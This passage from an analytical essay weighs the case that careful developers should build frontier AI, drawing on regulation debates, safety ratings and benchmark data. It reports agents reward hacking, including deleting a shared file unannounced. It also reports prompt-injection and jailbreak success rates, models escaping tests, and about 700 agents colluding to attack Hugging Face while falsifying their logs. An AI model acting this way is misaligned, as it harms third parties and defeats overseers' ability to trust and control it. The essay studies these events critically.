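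Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them, because its lobbyists had promoted a weaker federal bill in October. He suggested that someone write the bill Amodei's essay describes and see whether the company supports it. That would be a fair test, because Amodei has promised that passing as much of his plan as possible will be one of his top priorities.

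### Whether governments would be more careful

A government with the right to decide may still decide badly. President Trump has called the idea of robots taking over a hoax, so his administration might approve models that a worried company would hold back. Officials could also reward friendly companies and punish others. In his June proposal, Amodei asked for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" and limited the government's blocking power to four listed dangers. Bengio wants to ensure that no single person, company or government can abuse such powerful AI. Carlsmith would ideally keep any single government from imposing this risk too, but is less sure this is feasible.

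These are good reasons to limit what officials can do with AI, but weaker reasons to leave the decision to companies. Even a careless government can add protection if it can only say no. Return to the five groups with a 41 percent chance that at least one proceeds with a harmful project. Suppose that the project also needs approval from a government that wrongly approves half of all harmful projects. If its mistakes are independent of theirs, the chance falls by half:

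41% × 50% = 20%

A government with a veto might also block good projects. If it relied on the companies' own evidence, its mistakes would not be independent of theirs, so the veto would help less.

Careless governments are much more worrying when they can push companies further than the companies want to go. Andreas Kirsch, who is campaigning for a union at Google DeepMind, says that the company relied on trusted leaders and a strong safety culture instead of formal governance, and that this failed when the Pentagon wanted a contract. Mowshowitz reports that 600 employees signed a letter urging the company not to give in. The company signed the contract anyway, on terms that Mowshowitz thinks let the Pentagon do whatever it wants. Both men criticize the deal, but it illustrates why a law that lets officials block a model should also protect a company that refuses to build one.

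## The objection that the argument serves the companies that make it

Many people who distrust the AI companies' warnings do not expect a catastrophe, and they notice that the "right people" argument always concludes that the speaker should build the product. Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry influences the rules meant to restrain it so that they work to its advantage, often by keeping competitors out.

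Jensen Huang of Nvidia had put it more bluntly that June, saying that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, also quotes Anthropic's reply that Amodei had never claimed this and had asked for transparency rules that would bind Anthropic too.

Critics who raise this objection make three different charges. Some say the executives don't believe their own warnings. Others say the executives believe them but let self-interest bias their judgment. Still others say nobody should hold so much power, however honest they are. Evidence for one charge often doesn't support the others.

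### Whether the fear is genuine

In September 2026 Huang said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. According to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026), he thought the people warning of doom had to have "ulterior reasons", because it made no sense to him that they were also the ones building the technology. But the "right people" argument gives them a reason to build what they warn about, and they could sincerely act on it even if it is a bad reason.

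As evidence, Sacks says that Anthropic repeatedly releases a new model alongside research on extreme misuse. The Indian Express traces the complaint to 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director and the company withheld its largest GPT-2 model for fear of spam and propaganda. OpenAI released the model about nine months later, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse". This suggests that OpenAI overestimated the danger, but it doesn't show that the company invented it.

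The evidence that these fears are sincere is fairly strong. Shane Legg gave his odds of extinction in 2011, when DeepMind had nothing to sell. Altman and Musk discussed the danger in private emails years before a lawsuit exposed them. Coxon wrote that executives sound more afraid in private than in the press, and one would expect the reverse if the fear were a sales pitch. Albergotti, who has little patience for corporate spin, also concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Sincere fear can still be good advertising, since a model that can break into any computer sounds worth paying for.

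The commentator Liron Shapira accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried and thinks this makes matters worse. In a debate that Albergotti describes, Shapira accused the company of "tractability washing". He argued that Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI by building it while presenting safety as a problem the company can solve.

### What the founders stand to gain

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, in the largest stock market flotation in history. The sale of 980 million shares at $83 each raised $81.3 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The shares closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion including employees' options and restricted shares. The seven founders together hold about 10 percent, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers'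 *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. They also sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. At $83 each, those shares brought them about $1.9 billion.

Every 10 percent fall in Anthropic's share price costs the founders about $15 billion on paper, and an announcement that the company was stopping would probably cause a much larger fall. Amodei wrote in January that all the founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which would still leave them about $30 billion. The pledge makes simple greed a less likely explanation of their conduct, but it doesn't remove the appeal of status or influence, and a founder who plans to give a fortune to good causes may want the company's value to rise even more because of that plan.

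On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He may well mean it, but the offering also made millionaires of thousands of his employees, the people who would have to tell him that a model was too dangerous to train.

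Anthropic's rivals have similar financial interests. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, raised $75 billion in its own initial public offering in June, and OpenAI may go public in 2027.

### Why a founder's word is weak evidence

People tend to overestimate how careful they are. In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson asked American students to compare their driving with that of the other participants, and 88 percent rated themselves safer than the median driver, though at most half could have been.

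*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) shows how self-interest can bias judgment without any dishonesty. Students played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same evidence and guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,500 higher than the defendants'. The gap shrank to about $7,000 when students learned their side only after reading the evidence, so much of the bias came from reading it with a side already in mind. A founder judging which AI developers are careful also reads the evidence with a side already in mind.

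These were students playing for small sums, and executives may be better or worse at this. But suppose that 95 percent of careful founders would say that they were the careful ones, and that 80 percent of careless founders would say so too. If we started out thinking that a certain founder had a 30 percent chance of being careful, hearing the claim should raise that only slightly:

(30% × 95%) ÷ (30% × 95% + 70% × 80%) = 34%

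Statements that go against the speaker's interests are much better evidence than self-serving ones. When Evan Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, he gave its critics something to use against it, and readers don't need to speculate about his motives to explain why he said it.

The "right people" argument may be true even if it serves the companies that make it. A drug company profits from claiming that its drug works, but the claim may still be true, so a sensible regulator asks for the trial data instead of trusting the company or dismissing it. Likewise, a developer's motive matters most where the argument depends on the developer's own word, especially for the premise that it is more careful than the others. Motive matters much less for the premise that AI is coming regardless, which outsiders can judge for themselves.

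The critics have financial interests too. Nvidia, for example, would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, though it has also invested in Anthropic. Disqualifying everyone with a financial stake would exclude almost everyone who understands the industry from the debate.

### The capture and cartel charges

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which The American Conservative published in October 2026, grants that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions but argues that pacing would benefit established companies. They could spend less on training without fear that hungrier competitors would overtake them, while regulation stifled newcomers. The article compares this to "bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle's name for the alliance behind bans on Sunday liquor sales. The bans pleased preachers and also illegal sellers, who profited however sincere the preachers were.

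The article's best historical parallel is the American railroads, which lobbied for laws requiring them to publish their rates. This exposed any railroad that secretly undercut the agreed price. Embedded evaluators could do something similar for AI companies, since an inspector who can confirm that a rival is keeping its safety promises can also confirm that it isn't racing ahead.

AI companies can benefit from a joint slowdown even if AI is harmless. Suppose two companies each spend $40 billion a year on training, mainly to keep up with each other. If both cut this to $20 billion, neither loses customers to the other and each saves $20 billion. Both would welcome this agreement whether or not they feared AI, so an executive's support for a joint slowdown is weak evidence of fear. A company's decision to accept a delay while its rivals carry on is better evidence.

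Other parts of the charge are less convincing. The article says the companies need relief because they lose money, but Anthropic's prospectus reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026. Amodei's plan doesn't fix prices or divide up customers. The legislative framework Anthropic published in June would leave out nearly every start-up. It would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

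The suspicion about open-weights models is harder to dismiss. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, so a strict safety test could rule out most of the powerful ones, which are also Anthropic's cheapest competition. The American Conservative points out that Hugging Face couldn't use Claude to analyze an attack by OpenAI's agents, because Claude's safeguards restrict cybersecurity work. The company used GLM, an open Chinese model, instead.

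### Who pays the evaluators

Independent evaluation is the obvious remedy for self-serving judgment if the evaluators really are independent, which The American Conservative doubts. The evaluator METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but according to the magazine, part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The magazine also says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

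The personal ties are a fair reason to look closely at METR's work, but the work itself doesn't suggest favoritism. METR called Anthropic's case against misalignment "far from adequate" less than a month before the company sold shares to the public. The Accenture contract, if the article has it right, is more worrying, because an evaluator that receives $200 million a year from one client has a strong reason not to lose that client.

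Good evidence shows that this kind of arrangement distorts results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 in which some factories instead had auditors who were randomly assigned, paid from a common fund and spot-checked. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* reports that Musk has suggested a different solution for AI, in which leading companies let their competitors test models before release. Competitors would have a strong reason to find faults, but also to exaggerate them.

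### The leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Rijo (2026) notes in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the 37-page text never names the company, but Anthropic confirmed it was behind the proposal.

The draft would make developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside evaluation every 180 days. The developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, at first for 45 days. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten more than $1 billion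 in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced in July. The main differences, drawn from Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and from comments by Charlie Bullock of LawAI, were these:

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
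|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a license and must meet set standards | Certify themselves |
| Later changes | Regulator has broad power to write rules | Almost no power to write rules |
| Stopping a model | Stronger emergency powers | Court order, with no deference to the regulator or evaluator |
| State laws | Overrides state laws on frontier AI safety | Does the same, and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

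Bullock said that without licenses, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was "viscerally angry" that the court would have to weigh the harm a suspension might do to the developer, but not the harm of leaving a dangerous model running. Mowshowitz pointed out that the attack on Hugging Face would not have met the threshold, because it killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. In June, Anthropic had opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, asked whether the draft met that standard, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026).

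The draft included good provisions on security and on AI that does AI research. It also let a court halt a model's use inside the company, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement. Bullock thought the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered. He also suggested an explanation other than profit, which was that broad powers to make rules and shut down models are the easiest for a hostile president to abuse. The administration had already forced Anthropic to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. Mowshowitz, however, concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone.

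Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied on October 18. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and promised to revise it. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and probably needed another look, and that the company was working on ways to stop developers from shopping around for lenient evaluators. He defended requiring a court order but accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power. By November 30, Amodei's own proposal had moved much closer to the critics' position. It called for testing by the government or licensed outside evaluators, and for a federal law that would let states set stricter rules.

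The episode fits the theory of self-interest better than Sacks's theory of capture. A company that was faking fear to burden its rivals with regulation would have asked for harsher rules than these. Sacks still objected that the draft would cover too many start-ups, iXBT reports, and he had some grounds, because the draft's threshold for computing power was a tenth of California's. But critics who treat Anthropic's support for strict rules as capture and its support for weak rules as self-protection leave it no way to show good faith.

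Anthropic's wider record is mixed. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). It also backed a Massachusetts AI safety bill whose wording OpenAI opposed, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports.

### Whether self-interest is enough to make AI safe

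Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks self-interest will lead companies to develop AI safely. Developers face "significant liability if their models cause harm", he argues, and customers will choose AI agents they can trust, so a company that neglects alignment will fall behind. Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns because this was "clearly the right thing for people and for us", and it did not ask anyone else to slow down.

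If he is right, the "right people" argument is much weaker, because the market would push every developer to be careful and it would matter little who came first. He is probably right about faults that customers notice, since an agent that deletes its user's files, for example, will not sell.

Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it has. Once the harm exceeds what the company is worth, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. American agencies value a life at roughly $13 million when they weigh the cost of safety rules. At that rate, a disaster that killed a million people would do $13 trillion of harm, and a developer worth $1.5 trillion could pay for less than an eighth of it.

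### Power in honest hands

Some critics would object even if every founder were sincere and clear-sighted. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supports embedded evaluators and deliberate pacing, but warns that oversight must not become concentrated in a handful of companies. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he is not trying to ruin the leading developers. His worry applies to any arrangement in which the companies that build the most powerful models also write the safety standards and choose the inspectors.

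Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defense contractor Palantir, calls one strain of AI safety thinking "Marxism-Leninism for the algorithmic age" because, he argues, it lets a small group that claims special knowledge restrict everyone else. The comparison is exaggerated, but the "right people" argument does require the public to trust a judgment of danger that few outsiders can check.

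Jack Dorsey, who used to run Twitter, wants tough independent scrutiny and competitive open-source models, so that no company controls the frontier. This would spread power more widely than any board or trust could. But nobody could then withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous, a risk close to the one Hassabis warned Musk about in 2016.

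## The evidence on how much developers differ in safety

A founder's claim to be careful is weak evidence, but outsiders can check parts of it. They have graded AI companies' policies, run the same tests on different companies' models, and investigated one of the worst accidents so far.

### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the broadest comparison. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2 and a D 1.

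| Company | Overall | Score | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | 0.88 | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
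| Mistral (France) | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Anthropic scored more than two full grades above Mistral, but the top three companies were less than one grade apart. One company each from the United States, China and Europe failed, so a developer's home country is a poor guide to its grade, although the top four are all American-owned.

"Existential safety" covers how a company plans to keep control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. The "right people" argument is mainly about the danger of losing that control. No company got more than a D+, and the reviewers judged the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate".

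The index relies mostly on what companies choose to publish. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor safety from poor transparency, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, and they are also the top five in the ranking. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may itself raise a company's grade. xAI, which had answered for every earlier edition, didn't answer this time and fell from fourth place to seventh.

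The institute also isn't neutral, since one indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own Statement on Superintelligence. Mistral, which releases open-weights models, replied that the index doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. But these complaints can't explain most of the differences between companies, since Anthropic scored well ahead of Meta on the same indicators, and both answered the survey.

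SaferAI, a nonprofit, grades only published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In its 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, and SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and gives a supporting quotation and reasons for every score.

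SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagreed about Google DeepMind. SaferAI placed it slightly below Meta because it had made few firm commitments, even though it did some good safety research. The Future of Life Institute, which gives credit for research and testing as well as promises, placed it well ahead of Meta.

### The same tests on different companies' models

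Ratings of policies don't measure how a company's models behave. The best evidence of that comes from one evaluator running the same tests on every company's models. The largest recent collection of such tests is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

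One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies the check on its work without properly doing the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

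| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from Nvidia and from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot also cheated in more than 10 percent of runs, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

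The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic here may mean little. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one of them and never in the others would score 4 percent, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between the two companies, though not for Grok's 50.9 percent. The results also vary a great deal within one company. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, so knowing who developed a model is a rough guide to how that company's next model will behave.

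One of Gray Swan's founders, Zico Kolter, joined the board of the winner, OpenAI, in 2024, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests. But there is no sign that Gray Swan consistently favors its partners. Nvidia helped it introduce 12 of the 17 benchmarks, and an Nvidia model did very badly on one of the most important.

That benchmark measures prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an agent reading it will obey them. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attacks succeeded 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7 percent against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only 2.3 percent against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent against its Gemini 4 Carbon. Google DeepMind made some of the models that best resisted attack and also the model that cheated most.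 Whitehead (2026) notes in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weights models did particularly badly on prompt injection.

Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons the rate was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. The gap matters less against someone who keeps trying. If every attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be:

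GPT-6.2 Astra: 1 − 0.986^50 = 51%

Gemini 4 Neon: 1 − 0.943^50 = 95%

One model is four times as safe as the other on a single attempt but less than twice as safe over 50, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't, and a company may notice and ban someone who makes 50 of them.

An earlier competition suggests that no developer has solved the problem. According to results from March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and some attempts succeeded against every model (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government testing institutes in Britain and the United States helped design the competition. The American institute, part of the standards agency NIST, also helped publish the findings. In Gray Swan's November challenge, attackers succeeded in 0.3 percent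 of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models and in 11.4 percent against the least resistant.

### What open models do to the comparison

Several of the weakest safety results come from open-weights models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation that found GLM-5.2, Z.ai's leading open model, only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in capability but far behind in safety. Similarly, a DeepSeek model complied with nearly all malicious requests in an earlier test by the American government.

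For misuse, a large gap in safety between developers can weaken the "right people" argument, because a criminal whom Claude refuses can use a different model. In the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, a speaker from the nonprofit FAR AI said that "for a lot of risks we're only as safe as the least safe model".

A careful developer can still delay the danger by keeping the most capable models out of criminals' hands, but its safeguards don't protect anyone from an open model that catches up. The Center for AI Safety reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. Defenders can do a lot in half a year, as Anthropic's early access program for Mythos was meant to show.

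A developer's own carelessness, by contrast, can directly cause loss of control. Differences in how well companies train and supervise their agents therefore matter more to the "right people" argument than differences in how well their chatbots refuse harmful requests.

### Who publishes a safety framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a frontier AI safety policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. No company from mainland China is on the list, and neither is Mistral. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one.

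A Chinese company without a framework may still be following Chinese law, which requires companies to label AI-generated content and report incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited these requirements with giving Chinese firms stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators. However, the institute's 2026 reviewers criticized leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

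A company that has a safety framework will not necessarily act on it. xAI has one, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about releasing the model. OpenAI's leaders can override their safety advisory group. It is unclear who could halt a release at Google DeepMind if executives wanted it to go ahead. Anthropic's framework got the best grade, a B-, but the reviewers wanted its verbal thresholds replaced with numerical ones.

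Documents that apply a framework to particular models are more useful, because outsiders can't review a company's reasoning unless the company publishes it. METR was able to find serious weaknesses in Anthropic's August risk report because Anthropic had written its reasoning down.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days.

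These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published in August. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass it by cheating, and were less interested in stealing answers. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. Some took risks with their own results to gather information for the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and the investigators found small falsified passages in roughly 7 percent of the records they checked.

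OpenAI had built the agents, chosen the test and supervised it, so this was a failure of control inside a company that most raters place second for safety. Hundreds of the agents worked together against OpenAI's wishes, and the damage reached a company that had no part in the experiment. The agents were only pursuing a test score, not trying to seize power or harm people.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read about 1,300 records, many with the help of unreliable AI agents because there was too much text to read on their own. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later intrusion into its own systems. It could also remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to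 their conclusions except where they noted it.

### Incidents at other companies

Anthropic disclosed escapes of its own that summer. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that models at both companies got out of internal tests and hacked other companies. In August, a British safety evaluation found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorized actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). That finding is especially useful because it didn't rely on the companies' own reports. By September, AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay in their testing environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

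The best-known failures at xAI, Meta and Google are of a different kind. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts, and the company apologized. A few months later Grok made sexualized images of women and minors at users' request. In August 2025 Meta confirmed that its internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. It removed the passage allowing this after a reporter asked about it. Google released Gemini 2.5 in 2025 without the safety information developers usually provide. Google and OpenAI also face lawsuits alleging that their chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who then killed themselves, though courts have not yet decided most of these claims.

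The failures at xAI and Meta are better evidence of carelessness than the escapes are, because a company can forbid its chatbot to flirt with children without a scientific breakthrough. The escapes involved more capable models at companies that were working on the problem, which makes them better evidence of danger. If the most careful developers also build the most capable agents, their accidents may be worse than those of a careless rival.

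Anthropic has also drawn criticism for its military work, which its ratings mostly don't reflect. A company can be unusually careful about losing control of its models and still sell them for uses that many people find reckless. The Future of Life Institute cites Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. When reporters pressed Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

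### Why counting incidents misleads

The public knows about most of these escapes because the companies looked for them and then told people. The number of incidents the public hears about is a product of three things:

Reported incidents = actual incidents × share the company notices × share it discloses

Suppose that a careful company has 10 serious incidents, notices 80 percent of them and discloses them all. A careless one has 40, notices 20 percent and discloses a quarter of those:

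Careful company: 10 × 80% × 100% = 8

Careless company: 40 × 20% × 25% = 2

A careless company can have four times as many incidents as a careful one but appear to have a quarter as many. The absence of known escapes at xAI or DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence that their agents stay contained.

User reports bypass the companies' own filters but have other problems. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has gathered 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents and classes 121 of them as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and an AI model sorted them into categories. They come largely from sites programmers use, so a company whose agents are popular with programmers will collect more complaints even if those agents behave better than its rivals'.

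Disclosure also depends on what happens to companies that disclose. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in influenced judgment calls they made in drafting and editing the report, though they stand by their conclusions. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, and executives will know this when they decide whether to report the next one.

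Developers still choose whether to give outside investigators access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and that Anthropic then removed the most important evidence from the published report. Anthropic said the data was proprietary and could help competitors. It has promised to admit six METR staff as embedded evaluators, which is more than most developers allow, but it can still decide what the public sees.

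METR has called for independent investigations that would make incidents easier to compare. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived anyone. They would then try to find what in training caused the behavior and judge whether the developer's remedy would work. Each investigation could take weeks or months. The investigations would help most if they were mandatory for all developers, because the companies that now volunteer are probably not the ones with the most to hide.

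### How large the gaps are

How close the best developer is to being safe enough matters more than how much safer it is than the worst. One way to compare the two is to measure how much of the gap between the worst developer and an adequate standard the best has closed. There is no agreed standard, so the figures below assume that adequate means a B on the Future of Life Institute's scale, 70 percent on SaferAI's, and no cheating on Gray Swan's test. Gray Swan says a developer should aim for a cheating rate "very close to 0%".

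| Measure | Worst | Best | Adequate (assumed) | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks (SaferAI, five companies) | 18% | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Existential safety (Future of Life Institute) | F, or 0 | D+, or 1.3 | B, or 3.0 | 43% |
| All six areas (Future of Life Institute) | 0.33 | 2.66 | 3.0 | 87% |
| Cheating by agents (Gray Swan) | 62.8% | 0.8% | 0% | 99% |

Developers differ widely in the behavior of the models they now sell. Their plans to control far more capable systems differ much less, relative to how far they still have to go. A stricter standard would make the leaders look worse. If the target is an A, the figure for existential safety falls from 43 to 33 percent.

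Someone who cares mainly about misuse and ordinary dishonesty in current models has good grounds for preferring some developers to others. The case is weaker for superintelligence, where the best grade is a D+ and the reviewers were judging plans that nobody has had to carry out. None of these measures can be converted into a probability of catastrophe. So neither the almost 80-fold difference in cheating rates nor the twofold difference in framework scores confirms the assumption, used in earlier examples, that a careful developer's system is half as dangerous as a careless one's.

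Even the strongest result is hard to extrapolate to future models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in November an OpenAI model had the lowest cheating rate that Gray Swan had measured. OpenAI may have learned from the attack and fixed much of the problem, or it may have trained its models to behave well in situations that resemble tests. Public benchmarks also mostly cover released models, while the agents in the July attack included an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. The "right people" argument depends on how developers handle such models, which outsiders can't yet compare.

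## The evidence on whether careful developers stay careful and raise others' standards

Comparing developers at a single moment doesn't show whether they are becoming more or less careful. Critics of the "right people" argument predict a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts back on safety because its rivals do, and a careful company becomes less careful the longer it competes. Amodei predicts a race to the top, in which careful companies lead the others to raise their standards. The companies have now competed long enough to check both predictions, and each could be partly right.

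### Anthropic's promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of whether competition makes a careful company less careful, because Anthropic wrote down in advance what it would do. The 2023 version sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Once a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards in place before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

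The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

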